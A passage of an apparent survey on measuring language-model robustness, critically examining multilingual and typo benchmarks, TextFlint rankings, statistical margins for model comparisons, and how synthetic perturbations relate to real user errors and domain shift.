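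K and colleagues argue that uncorrected templates still give a good estimate of a model's abilities, because failure rates before and after correction correlated at 0.97 or higher. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because failure rates ranged from about 10% to 90% across the six types of test, and errors of several points would barely affect a correlation over that range. The uncorrected tests can identify a model's worst areas, but they are too imprecise to compare languages whose failure rates are a few points apart.

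### Templates that handle grammar

Hlavnova and Ruder developed M2C (Multilingual Morphological Checklist) for languages in which words change form to match one another. In the template `{first_name} est {adj.<first_name.GENDER>}`, the second slot takes an adjective that matches the gender of the name in the first. Users can add their own rules. Italian needs one that chooses the article by how the noun begins, because "the" is "il" before "treno" (train), "l'" before "hotel" and "lo" before "studente" (student).

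Each test item consists of a short passage and a question. In one Italian item, a book and some pens are next to a table. Leonardo puts the pens on the floor, and the model has to say where the book is. The researchers wrote templates in 12 languages and generated 2,000 items from each template. They listed the word forms by hand because the available software for generating them is unreliable in some languages. Its accuracy is above 90% in many languages but only 23% in Arabic.

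PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, did best of the five models tested. It averaged 98.1% in English, 88.7% in Finnish and 83.9% in Swahili on the ten kinds of question that all the languages shared. These models are now old, but the results show how one kind of question can distort a language's average.

In Finnish, PaLM 2 scored 0% on conditional comparisons but at least 87.5% on each of the other nine kinds of question. In a Chinese example of a conditional comparison, a woman would buy a flat if it were smaller and a computer if it were cheaper, and the model must say what she would buy if it were less big. Without these questions, PaLM 2's average would be 98.5% in Finnish and 98.9% in English, so they account for almost the entire gap between the two languages. Because the many conditional comparisons were made from the same pattern, the zero probably reflects one repeated mistake, either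 by the model or in the rules for accepting an answer. PaLM 2 was weak on more kinds of question in Swahili, where it scored below 70% on four.

Many answers also had to be in the correct grammatical form. In Slovak, "trináste" (thirteenth) is wrong if the answer is "trinásť" (thirteen). About half of the largest PaLM model's errors on Slovak negation were mistakes of form, such as a wrong ending or accent. English words have fewer forms, so a test of understanding in English also tests grammar in Slovak.

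Four further tests cover features that a translated English test would miss. The table gives accuracy for PaLM 2 and the largest PaLM model.

| Language and feature | Example | Largest PaLM | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish possessives | "koulu" (school) becomes "kouluni" (my school) | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Russian verbs of motion | Different forms for a single trip and a habitual one | 90.0% | 99.4% |
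| Chinese measure words | 本 for books, 辆 for vehicles | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Swahili time | 11:30 a.m. is 5:30 in the morning, counted from sunrise | 13.6% | 69.0% |

The Swahili result matters in practice because a model that translates the words correctly but ignores the different clock will give a time six hours off. M2C creates new test items, so it measures accuracy on chosen features of a language rather than a drop in performance.

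### Typing errors in twelve languages

MulTypo, developed by Zhao and colleagues, measures how much typing errors lower a model's performance. It covers 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Greek, Hindi and Russian, and uses a keyboard layout for each. It can replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, insert an extra letter, delete a letter or swap two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, because such swaps often come from badly timed hand movements. It is more likely to add errors to long words, and it leaves numbers unchanged so that the answer to a maths problem stays the same.

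To check whether the errors looked human, the researchers asked at least 15 people per language to judge 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 with random errors. English readers found an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the random ones. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten other languages. But in Arabic the figures were 6.0 and 6.6, so its errors looked no more natural than random ones.

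The researchers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and translation. The table shows each language's average score on clean text, its average score with one typing error for every ten words, and the relative drop.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 (−2.0%) | 62.3 → 58.8 (5.6%) | 57.5 → 55.8 (3.0%) |
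| French | 53.6 → 52.1 (2.8%) | 54.8 → 53.0 (3.3%) | 46.3 → 43.4 (6.3%) |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 (1.5%) | 52.9 → 50.8 (4.0%) | 40.9 → 38.3 (6.4%) |
| Greek | 55.3 → 55.4 (−0.2%) | 47.6 → 44.5 (6.5%) | 39.1 → 37.1 (5.1%) |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 (11.9%) | 55.0 → 52.4 (4.7%) | 41.9 → 35.3 (15.8%) |
| Arabic | 51.3 → 46.3 (9.7%) | 47.2 → 44.6 (5.5%) | 30.6 → 28.5 (6.9%) |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 (9.4%) | 41.0 → 36.9 (10.0%) | 26.9 → 24.6 (8.6%) |
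| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 (10.6%) | 38.3 → 31.6 (17.5%) | 20.3 → 19.1 (5.9%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust to typing errors in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. They describe English as among the most robust languages in all three model families. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but in the Qwen family English had a larger drop than French, German, Russian and Arabic. Greek, which has its own alphabet, had no drop in the Gemma family. Hindi supports their conclusion most clearly, with a drop of 8.6% to 10.0% in every family.

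Gemma's English score rose by 1.1 points when the text contained typing errors. The errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about a point may be random variation.

Gemma models were also more robust to typing errors when translating from English than when translating into it. The errors are always in the source text, so this result fits the finding that Gemma handles errors in English well.

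The method of generating errors can affect scores more than the language does. One Gemma model was tested on maths problems in four languages, with errors from three sources. At 40 errors per 100 words, it scored 42.7% with MulTypo, 36.2% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0% with random errors. The paper says that MulTypo's effects generally lie between those of the other two, but at the highest rate, 70 errors per 100 words, MulTypo lowered scores the least on all five tests. One possible reason for the large gap in mathematics is that MulTypo does not change numbers. The Wikipedia collection also contains more than typing errors, because some edits replace a word with one of different meaning.

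### Choosing which Polish words to alter

Chrabąszcz and colleagues wanted tests that target the most important words in a text without the expense of running a large model many times. Their framework uses a proxy model, a small classifier that stands in for the large one:

1. They train the proxy on a Polish task, such as classifying reviews by sentiment.
2. A method called SHAP estimates how much each word contributes to the proxy's answer.
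3. A program alters between one and ten of the most important words. For character errors, it changes at most four characters per word.
4. They give the original and altered texts to the large models.

The framework searches for damaging places to alter, as an attack does, but it never queries the model under test, which makes it similar to a transformation. Altering the words that SHAP ranked highest made the proxy models fail more often than altering random words did.

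The researchers tested three large models on five Polish test sets. For two of these sets, the table lists each model's original accuracy, followed by the attack success rate.

| Test set and model | Original accuracy | Keyboard errors | Missing diacritics | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and hotel reviews: Bielik | 40% | 30.2% | 13.4% | 24.2% |
| Medical and hotel reviews: Mistral 7B | 68% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
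| Medical and hotel reviews: Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Cyberbullying: Bielik | 65% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Cyberbullying: Mistral 7B | 82% | 34.8% | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Cyberbullying: Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 14.8% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Bielik was built for Polish, yet it was the least robust model in every column. Its accuracy on the original texts was also low, so many of its correct answers may have been guesses that would change easily. On the cyberbullying test, a proxy that had failed to learn gave every message the same label and still scored 87%, matching the best of the three large models. The large models' accuracy on that test is therefore weak evidence that they understood the messages.

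The cyberbullying messages came from Twitter, so they were probably much shorter than the reviews. Altering up to ten words could damage most of a tweet but only a small part of a long review. This may explain why the same kind of error made Mistral lose 35% of its correct answers on the cyberbullying messages but only 3% on the reviews.

Removing diacritics did little harm to Mistral, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the model handles missing diacritics well. Their measure does not fully support this, because some words have no diacritics to remove. If many of the chosen words stayed the same, the success rate would be low whatever the model's abilities. Spelling errors that depend on particular letters, such as "rz", raise the same problem.

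The paper presents Polish as a language in which models may be especially vulnerable. The three models make mistakes on altered Polish texts, but the paper reports no matching test in English to show whether they would do better there. It also warns that similar alterations could help harmful requests get past a model's safeguards, although the experiments covered only classification.

According to the paper, other languages would need their own lists of diacritic and spelling errors and a database of word relations, while the remaining alterations could stay as they are. This underestimates the work, because keyboard layouts differ and each task needs labelled texts to train the proxy. The Polish training sets had about 4,300 to 10,000 items, and a language with few resources may not have sets of that size.

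### Why drops in different languages are hard to compare

One typing error per ten words is more severe in some languages than in others. Swahili puts the subject, the tense and the verb into one word, so "anasoma" means "he reads", with "na" marking the present. Replacing the "n" with a "t" gives "atasoma", or "he will read", because "ta" marks the future. English uses a separate word for the future, so a single wrong letter is less likely to change the tense. However, a Swahili sentence may have fewer words than its English translation, and would then receive fewer errors at the same rate.

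The tokeniser may add to the difference. Tokenisers tend to keep common English words whole and split words from less common languages into smaller pieces. A typing error changes these pieces, and the model may have rarely or never seen the new combination. The typing-error and Polish studies do not separately measure how much of a drop this causes.

Low original scores can make a language look robust, just as they can make a weak model look robust. OLMo models lost only 5.9% in Bengali, less than in French or German, but they scored just 20.3 on clean Bengali text.

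A language's average score also depends on which tasks it includes. Zhao and colleagues found that typing errors hurt performance much more in mathematics than in inference, and their test sets don't all cover the same languages. Models may therefore appear less robust in a language whose average includes a maths test. The Arabic and Hindi maths problems also came from separate adaptations, so translation quality could affect those scores.

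MulTypo assigns one keyboard layout to each language, and M2C uses one set of grammatical rules. Neither tests dialects or sentences that mix two languages, so a model that scores well in standard Hindi may still fail on a message that switches between Hindi and English.

Some of the differences come from the models. Under MulTypo's errors, the relative drop in Russian was 4.7% for Qwen, 11.9% for Gemma and 15.8% for OLMo. Only two of the three families were less robust in Russian than in English.

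A fairer comparison would use the same questions in every language, with translations checked by native speakers. Testers could then adjust the error rate in each language until human readers lost the same amount of accuracy in all of them. If a model still lost more accuracy in Bengali than in English, more severe errors in the Bengali text would be a much less likely explanation.

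## Can a test suite show which of two models is more robust?

A test suite can show which of two models better handles a particular change to a particular set of texts. Showing which is more robust overall is harder, because the ranking often depends on the test.

In the results that Gui and colleagues published for TextFlint, which model scores higher depends on the transformation. Among eight natural language inference models, ALBERT-xxlarge, a large relative of BERT, had the best score (79.1%) under AddSent, which adds irrelevant text, and the worst (46.8%) under NumWord, which replaces a number. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, BERT-base beat the older TD-LSTM 37.2% to 22.4% under RevTgt, which reverses the opinion in question, but lost 56.0% to 81.4% under AddDiff, which adds a new aspect with the opposite sentiment.

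### How the mix of tests decides the winner

A tester who wants one score per model has to decide how much weight to give each test. The table combines the two sentiment results using three different weightings.

| Weight of RevTgt | Weight of AddDiff | BERT-base | TD-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 51.3 | 66.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| 75% | 25% | 41.9 | 37.2 |

BERT-base ranks higher only if RevTgt gets more than about 63% of the weight. The right weighting depends on what the tester needs the model to do, so it cannot be determined from the scores alone.

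Even with equal weights, the result depends on which tests are in the suite. The next table compares ALBERT-xxlarge with RoBERTa-large on inference, using a plain average each time. SwapAnt replaces words with their antonyms, and Overlap creates sentence pairs that share most of their words.

| Tests in the average | ALBERT-xxlarge | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent and NumWord | 63.0 | 61.2 |
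| The same two and SwapAnt | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| The same three and Overlap | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Each added test changes which model leads, even though the models stay the same. Pooling all the items instead of averaging the test scores would probably favour ALBERT-xxlarge, because AddSent can alter almost any sentence pair and so would supply most of the items.

A suite's average score also depends on how many tests of each type it includes. Six of Brittlebench's 15 alterations change words, so a plain average over all 15 gives word changes 40% of the weight.

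A model can score well on a badly balanced suite while ignoring the text. By the estimates given earlier, a program that answered "positive" to every review would score about 17% under RevTgt, 76% under AddDiff and 79% under RevNon, which reverses the opinions about the other aspects. Its average would be 57%, above BERT-base's 49%. TD-LSTM averaged 61%, and its scores on the three tests were only about one to six points above this program's. Its apparent robustness may therefore come largely from a tendency to answer "positive". Two of the three tests keep the correct answer the same, so weighting them equally favours models that seldom change their answers.

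The eight inference models form 28 pairs. In 12 of these, one model scores higher on all four tests, so it ranks ahead under any weighting. RoBERTa-large, for example, beats BERT-base on all four. In the other 16 pairs, a tester could put either model ahead by choosing the weights.

### Different items behind each score

Scores under different transformations often come from different items. Gui and colleagues chose 847 restaurant reviews with obvious opinion words, but RevNon could alter only 582 of them. On the original text, all ten models scored slightly higher for these 582 reviews than for the full 847, so the smaller set was probably a little easier.

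Two models can still be compared under RevNon if both answered the same 582 reviews. Differences in which items were altered affect comparisons between one model's RevNon score and another's RevTgt score, or between results from two papers. The results also don't measure robustness on reviews without obvious opinion words.

The choice of measure can also mean that models are judged on different subsets of items. The loss rate, for example, counts only the items that a model first got right, so a stronger model is usually judged on more of the hard items. In the earlier example, Model A got 90 of 100 original questions right and lost 11 of them after the alteration, while Model B got 70 right and lost 12. Suppose both models got the same 66 original questions right, and the losses were distributed as follows.

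| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses among the 66 shared questions | 5 (7.6%) | 11 (16.7%) |
| Losses among the model's other correct answers | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Overall loss rate | 12.2% | 17.1% |

Of the questions both models answered correctly before the text was changed, Model B gets more than twice as many wrong afterward as Model A. The overall rates make the models look closer because Model A had answered more hard questions correctly and so had more of them to get wrong. Comparing only the shared questions corrects for this, but those questions are mainly easier ones.

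### How large must a gap be?

A test set is a sample, so another set of similar texts would give slightly different scores. With 582 items and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Under RevNon, BERT-base scored 52.5% and BERT+aspect 57.0%, a gap of 4.6 points, or about 27 reviews. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin for the gap would be 5.7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

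A paired test can give a clearer answer because both models classify the same reviews. McNemar's test uses only the reviews that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of them.

Gui and colleagues do not report results for individual reviews, so the two rows in this table are hypothetical. Both are consistent with a gap of 27 reviews.

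| Only BERT+aspect right | Only BERT-base right | Margin for the gap | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 27 | 3.0 points | About 0.3% |
| 158 | 131 | 5.7 points | About 11% |

In the first row, the models mostly succeed and fail on the same reviews, so the difference between them is clear. In the second, they disagree about as often as two unrelated models would, so pairing the results doesn't make the difference clearer. A reader with only the two accuracy scores cannot tell which row better describes the models.

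Romanou and colleagues applied McNemar's test to their chain-of-thought results for Claude Opus 4.5, where the split was 3,413 to 1,454 in favour of reasoning. Chance cannot plausibly explain a split this uneven. However, the 83,870 questions probably include several altered versions of the same originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 83,870 separate questions would.

The NumWord results support the claim that ALBERT-xxlarge handled changed numbers worse than RoBERTa-large, but not that it was the worst of the eight models. ALBERT-xxlarge scored lowest, 7.9 points behind RoBERTa-large, the best model on that test, and 1.9 points (15 correct answers) behind the next lowest. The test set seems to have had 775 items, which gives an unpaired margin of about five points, so only the gap with RoBERTa-large is outside the margin.

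Comparing two drops requires more data than comparing two scores, because each drop contains the random variation of both an original and an altered result. Models A and B had drops of ten and four points on 100 questions. If their changes were unrelated, the margin of error for that six-point difference would be about 11 points, and reducing it to six would take about 330 questions. A tester can calculate the margin from real data by subtracting one model's change from the other's on each question and measuring how much the results vary.

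Training adds another source of variation. Gui and colleagues report scores on the altered reviews twice, once in their main results and once as the starting point for retraining. Under RevTgt, TD-LSTM scores 22.4% and the plain LSTM 19.3% in the main results, but in the other table TD-LSTM scores 16.6% and the LSTM 24.9%. Another model, MGAN, scores 26.1% in one table and 15.0% in the other. The paper does not explain the differences, but separate training runs are a likely cause. Comparing two model designs therefore requires training several copies of each. The contrast between BERT-base and TD-LSTM is more reliable because it appears in both tables.

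### Unequal starting scores

When two models start from different scores, which one appears more robust can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. Under CrossCategory, the test with ambiguous names, Google's name recognition service lost fewer points than Microsoft's (30.8 against 39.3) but a larger percentage of its original score (52% against 48%).

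Comparisons are cleanest between models with the same starting score, provided the test items were not picked to make the scores match. BERT+aspect and LCF-BERT, another BERT model, both scored 90.3% on the 847 original reviews. Under RevTgt, BERT+aspect scored 62.6% and LCF-BERT 53.5%. Under AddDiff, LCF-BERT led by 86.8% to 81.6%. Both gaps exceed the unpaired margins of error for sets of that size, so neither unequal starting scores nor sampling error is likely to explain the change of order. These figures suggest that the two models have different strengths, and which is more robust overall would again depend on the weight given to each test.

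### Attacks built against one model

An adversarial attack builds its texts to defeat one model, so reusing the successful texts on a second model is a different test from attacking the second model directly.

Suppose Model A answers 90 texts correctly, and an attack finds altered versions of 60 of them that it gets wrong. A tester then gives those 60 altered texts to Model B. Model A scores zero on them because the attack kept only texts that fooled Model A. Model B might get 40 right and look far more robust. But a direct attack on Model B might succeed on 42 of the 70 texts it answers correctly, which is 60%, compared with 67% for Model A.

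There are two fairer designs:

- The tester can attack both models separately, with the same recipe, the same limits on changes and the same number of permitted queries. This compares how easily each model can be defeated, although the final texts will differ.
- The tester can build the texts against a third model and give them to both. This compares the models on identical texts, but it may disadvantage whichever one resembles the third model more closely.

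The first design requires similar access to both models. Romanou and colleagues note that not all models reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so an attack that relies on these probabilities may be impossible on a commercial service. A weaker attack that works without them could make such a service look more robust than an open model tested with the stronger attack.

### Prompts, scoring and code

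For general language models, the prompt can change which model scores higher on altered questions, as Brittlebench's results for typing errors show. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3 32B scored 74.0% on the altered questions and Qwen3 8B scored 70.0%. With examples, the larger model scored only 59.6% and the smaller one 67.9%. The larger model led on the original questions in both settings, so a tester who used only one type of prompt would have missed the reversal.

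The scoring method can change which model ranks higher, even on unaltered questions. Romanou and colleagues report two sets of original scores for the same six test sets, both without worked examples. Llama 3.3 70B leads Qwen3 32B by 58.4% to 54.8% in one set of scores but trails it by 66.4% to 81.5% in the other. The paper describes two scoring methods, one that ranks the answer options by probability and one that reads the letter the model gives after reasoning. The change of method probably accounts for most of the difference, so comparing one model's score from the first set with the other model's score from the second would be meaningless.

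Code versions matter for the same reason. Two teams that both report CrossCategory results could have run different tests, because TextFlint's paper and its published code define CrossCategory differently.

Published tables can also contain copying errors. TD-LSTM's original score is listed as 86.4% for RevTgt but 84.4% for AddDiff, although both tests use the same 847 reviews and the other nine models' original scores match across the two. One of the two figures is probably a misprint. If 86.4% is correct, TD-LSTM's drop under AddDiff is 5.1 points instead of 3.1.

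### What Brittlebench's 63% figure counts

Concern about rankings that depend on a single prompt predates Brittlebench. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues called for evaluation with multiple prompts in *State of What Art?* (2024). Tran cites their work as evidence that single-prompt results are unreliable enough to justify reporting scores across many paraphrases.

Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models on each test set, applied one alteration and ranked the models again. The order changed in 63% of cases, which includes cases where only two neighbours swapped places. Tran describes this figure as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which would be a much stronger result.

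The paper also reports Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similar two rankings are. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Six models form 15 pairs. Swapping two adjacent models in one ranking reverses one pair and lowers the correlation by 0.057, from 1 to 0.94. Each further reversed pair lowers it by at least 0.057, so the correlation limits how many pairs can be reversed.

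| Alteration | Worked examples in the prompt? | Average correlation | Most pairs that can have reversed, on average, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words | Yes | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Typing errors | Yes | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Spaces around punctuation | No | 0.91 | 1.6 |
| Typing errors | No | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Quotation marks around the text | Yes | 0.74 | 4.6 |
| Quotation marks around the text | No | 0.67 | 5.7 |
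| Blank lines around the text | No | 0.63 | 6.4 |

On average across all 15 alterations and both types of prompt, at most about one pair in six reversed, but the effect depended heavily on the alteration. Splitting words barely changed the rankings when the prompt had examples, while quotation marks and blank lines changed them considerably.

Many of these changes in rank could occur between closely matched models that are equally robust. Suppose two models are one percentage point apart on 500 questions, and an alteration changes 10% of each model's results at random, with gains as likely as losses. The model that was behind would move ahead about 31% of the time. With two such pairs among the six models, the ranking would change about half the time. Romanou and colleagues do not test whether the changes in rank exceed what chance would produce. They report confidence intervals for the sizes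 of the drops, which they compute by resampling the test sets, not the questions within them.

The average scores suggest that rankings changed partly because some models scored close together. When the six models are given no worked examples, the order of their averages changes under six of the 15 alterations, each time because two adjacent models swap places. Four of those six swaps are between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were only 1.7 points apart before the alterations. This count is not strictly comparable with the one for single test sets, because averages are steadier than rankings on single test sets and the ranking analysis may use the paper's other set of scores.

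Other changes in ranking are too large to be explained by close scores. When prompts included worked examples, typing errors lowered Qwen3 32B's average by 18.3 points and moved it from first place to fourth. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's average by 27.3 points and moved it from second to fourth. Part of those losses may come from answers that the scoring program could not read, but sampling error alone would not produce them.

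### When a comparison is sound

A comparison of two models is on firm ground when it meets these conditions:

- The claim names the task, the test set and the kind of change, and the altered texts have passed a check of their gold labels.
- Both models answer the same altered texts, which the tester made without using either model. An attack is the exception, and then both models face the same recipe and limits.
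- The prompts, worked examples, scoring rule, toolkit version and settings are the same for both, and the tester publishes them. If a model needs its own prompt format, the tester tries several formats for each model.
- The report gives the original and altered scores, the number of items and a paired margin of error. Item-by-item results allow other people to check the calculation.
- The tester repeats the alterations with several random seeds, and also repeats the model's answers if they can vary between runs. For a comparison of model designs, the repetition covers training as well.
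- If there is an overall score, the tester chooses the weights before seeing the results, and checks whether other reasonable weights would change the order.

A model may score higher than another on every altered test set and still lose just as many points under some of the alterations. RoBERTa-large scored higher than BERT-base on all four of TextFlint's inference tests. Its score also dropped less under AddSent (22.4 points against 29.2) and SwapAnt (17.3 against 29.4). Under NumWord, however, the two drops were almost identical, at 33.9 and 33.8 points, so RoBERTa-large scored higher on that test only because it started with a higher score.

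## Do the results predict how a model copes with real input?

A large drop in a model's scores on altered texts can lead people to claim that it fails on those texts, that it would fail on the texts people actually write, or that it would fail in a new domain, such as a genre or subject missing from its training data. The scores show the first directly if the gold labels are correct. Gui and colleagues infer the second from the first when they conclude that most of the models they tested are "almost unusable in real scenarios". That conclusion needs evidence on how models handle real errors and how often people make them.

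### Artificial errors and the errors people make

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared how artificial and real errors affect systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, and used them to replace every word in the test set that had a known misspelling. In other copies of the test set, they swapped two neighbouring letters in each word of at least four letters, or replaced one letter in every word with a letter from an adjacent key. The table gives BLEU scores for three systems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

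| Language and system | Clean text | Swapped letters | Keyboard errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German: char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German: Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech: charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech: char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Czech: Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

Every system lost more than half its score on text with real errors, so the weakness was not limited to artificial tests. Artificial errors lowered scores further, but they also affected more words. Real misspellings were available for only 40% of the words in the German test set and 51% in the Czech one, so the scores do not show which kind of error does more harm per affected word.

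Scores on keyboard errors poorly predicted which Czech system would cope best with real errors. charCNN scored highest on keyboard errors and Nematus lowest, but the order reversed on real errors, where the gaps were small.

Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the real German errors by hand. About a third followed the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter, such as "Babysiter". Their methods for generating artificial errors were not designed to produce either kind. TextFlint comes somewhat closer to real errors, since Typos can delete letters and SpellingError uses a list of common misspellings.

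Wikipedia's edit history remains a popular source of real errors. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) adds misspellings from it to maths problems, and separately tests randomly inserted punctuation. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) uses revised versions of whole passages to test reading comprehension. Such edits may not be typical of what people send to a language model, because writers correct many slips before saving a page and the history mostly records the errors they overlooked.

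Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, checked whether people write the misspellings that adversarial attacks produce. They generated all the misspellings that several attacks could make from a list of offensive words, then searched for them in online comments. TextBugger, an attack that imitates typing errors, produced about 152,000 forms of more than 3,000 words, and 7.1% of these forms appeared in 34 million news comments. For five very common offensive words, at least 50 Reddit users had written 51.6% of TextBugger's forms, but none of the 31 forms from DeepWordBug, another of the attacks. People also altered words in ways that follow no fixed rule, such as repeating letters ("diiirty") or adding hyphens ("de-pres-sion").

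These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary typing errors, because people often disguise offensive words on purpose. A misspelling that nobody has written can also expose a real weakness. When Le and colleagues attacked BERT with spellings collected from the web, they succeeded on 71% to 82% of the texts, depending on the test set. TextBugger succeeded on 76% to 94%, so its less realistic spellings exaggerated the weakness only modestly.

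### How much damage is realistic?

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites research in which about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling. It treats a noise level of about 0.3 as closest to what users write, and 1.0 as an upper limit. TextFlint's default rate for Typos is also 0.3, and Brittlebench's rate for typing errors is 0.5. However, the nonstandard spellings in text messages probably include deliberate short forms such as "u" for "you", which a model trained on web text has seen many times. Text with random errors in 30% of its words is therefore likely to be harder for a model to read than a typical text message.

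The rate of misspelling greatly affects a model's score. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) inserted real misspellings into German text at several rates. Their translation model scored 34.2 on clean text, 32.7 when 2.4% of the words were misspelt, 27.9 at 9.7%, and 12.5 at 39.4%. A test at the highest rate would show the weakness clearly but greatly overstate the harm to someone who misspells one word in 40.

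The choice of changes can also be unrealistic. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) objects that researchers choose many common alterations to probe a model rather than to reproduce what users do. Its own alterations are based on the QWERTY keyboard layout, and the paper says the damage it measures is therefore the same as a deployed system receives. The German errors suggest that this claim is too strong, because many real misspellings come from sound and spelling rules, not from slips of the finger. The paper also points out that dictated text has its own errors. Transcription software can drop the underscores from code or replace a technical term with a similar-sounding word, and some newer software rewrites what the speaker said.

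### New domains

TextFlint's natural language inference results show that a model can cope with a new domain and still fail on altered texts. Gui and colleagues used the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, whose texts come from genres absent from the training set. The eight models did well on these genres but poorly once NumWord changed the numbers.

The 2020 study of new SQuAD test sets found that models can also lose accuracy on unaltered texts from a new domain. The drops varied so much with the source of the texts that a single robustness score could not have predicted them all.

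In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 to find out which changes of domain still cause trouble. They collected 101 pairs of training and test sets in which the test set came from another source or was designed to be difficult. They then trained 19 models on the 13 training sets. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the strongest systems of the time, let alone current ones.

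In 14 pairings of an ordinary test set with one from another source, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary set and lost no more than three points on the other. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers are unlikely to learn much from further work on these pairings. But only one of the 19 models had to meet this criterion, so a tester still has to check the particular model.

Ordinary accuracy was a worse guide on other tasks. Almost all the pairings for claim verification (checking a statement against evidence) and paraphrase identification still caused larger drops. No reading comprehension model scored above 90 on the ordinary set and kept that score elsewhere. Results also varied between test sets for the same task. Models trained on MultiNLI did well on its mismatched part and on SNLI, but struggled on another inference set, DNLI. Newer collections such as GLUE-X and BOSS,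 both from 2023, combine tests from different domains, but GLUE-X includes the two easier inference sets and leaves out DNLI.

Gupta and colleagues separately examined challenge sets, which researchers design to expose a suspected weakness. For each set, the table gives the best score among models that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test.

| Task | Challenge set | Best score | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
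|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Film reviews with small edits that change the verdict | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Inference | HANS: hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| Inference | HANS: hypothesis is an unbroken part of the premise | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| Inference | ANLI, third round: items people wrote to fool models | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrase identification | PAWS: pairs that share most of their words | 50.9 | 42.2 |
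| Reading comprehension | AddSent: a misleading sentence in the passage | 84.1 | 9.7 |

Some models that handled new genres well still failed on challenge sets. Gupta and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues (2021) to argue that these sets represent a different kind of change from ordinary shifts in genre or subject. A low score on ANLI is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail on, say, legal documents.

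### CheckLists, contrast sets and attacks

Models with good scores on ordinary tests also failed simple CheckList items. All 19 models scored above 89% on a standard test of detecting duplicate questions, but their CheckList accuracy varied widely and went as low as 51%. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 tests. Larger models usually did better, but the improvement levelled off, and accuracy on some tests fell by 10% from one model size to the next.

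On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. When every model does poorly on a test, the tester should check the gold labels for errors before attributing the low scores to the models.

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical items, usually with different correct answers. A person who knows the task creates one by slightly editing an existing test item. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" and "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" would be a contrast set if an expert had written the second review. Gardner and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 and scored models by consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. A model that relies on a shortcut might get the original right but will seldom get all the edited versions right too.

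Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a language model trained on most of the tasks, and gave it eight worked examples. On every collection of contrast sets, its consistency was well below its score on the original items. Asking it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any of them. Since 2020, consistency had improved greatly on four collections, including film reviews, but not on others, even where the score on the original items had risen.

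Part of the gap arises because a model must get every item in a set right. If it is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it gets all the items right in only 73% of sets of three. A fairer comparison would also report accuracy on the edited items alone. Contrast sets still have one major advantage over most transformations, because a person decides the new gold label. According to Gupta and colleagues, one expert can write about 1,000 items in a week.

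They are most sceptical of adversarial attacks. They added two conditions to the usual definition of a successful attack, requiring that the gold label still hold and that a separate attack-detection program miss the change. On inference items that GPT2-XL had got right, TextFooler's success rate fell from 94.9% under the usual definition to 6% under the stricter one.

The two conditions test different things. Wrong gold labels are a fault in the test. For three of the five attacks, they affected an average of 40% of the altered inference items. The detector protects the model but doesn't make it better at reading altered text. Gupta and colleagues trained the detector on TextFooler's output, so the fall to 6% is an especially favourable case. For DeepWordBug, the rate fell by 51.5 points on inference and 20.3 points on news classification.

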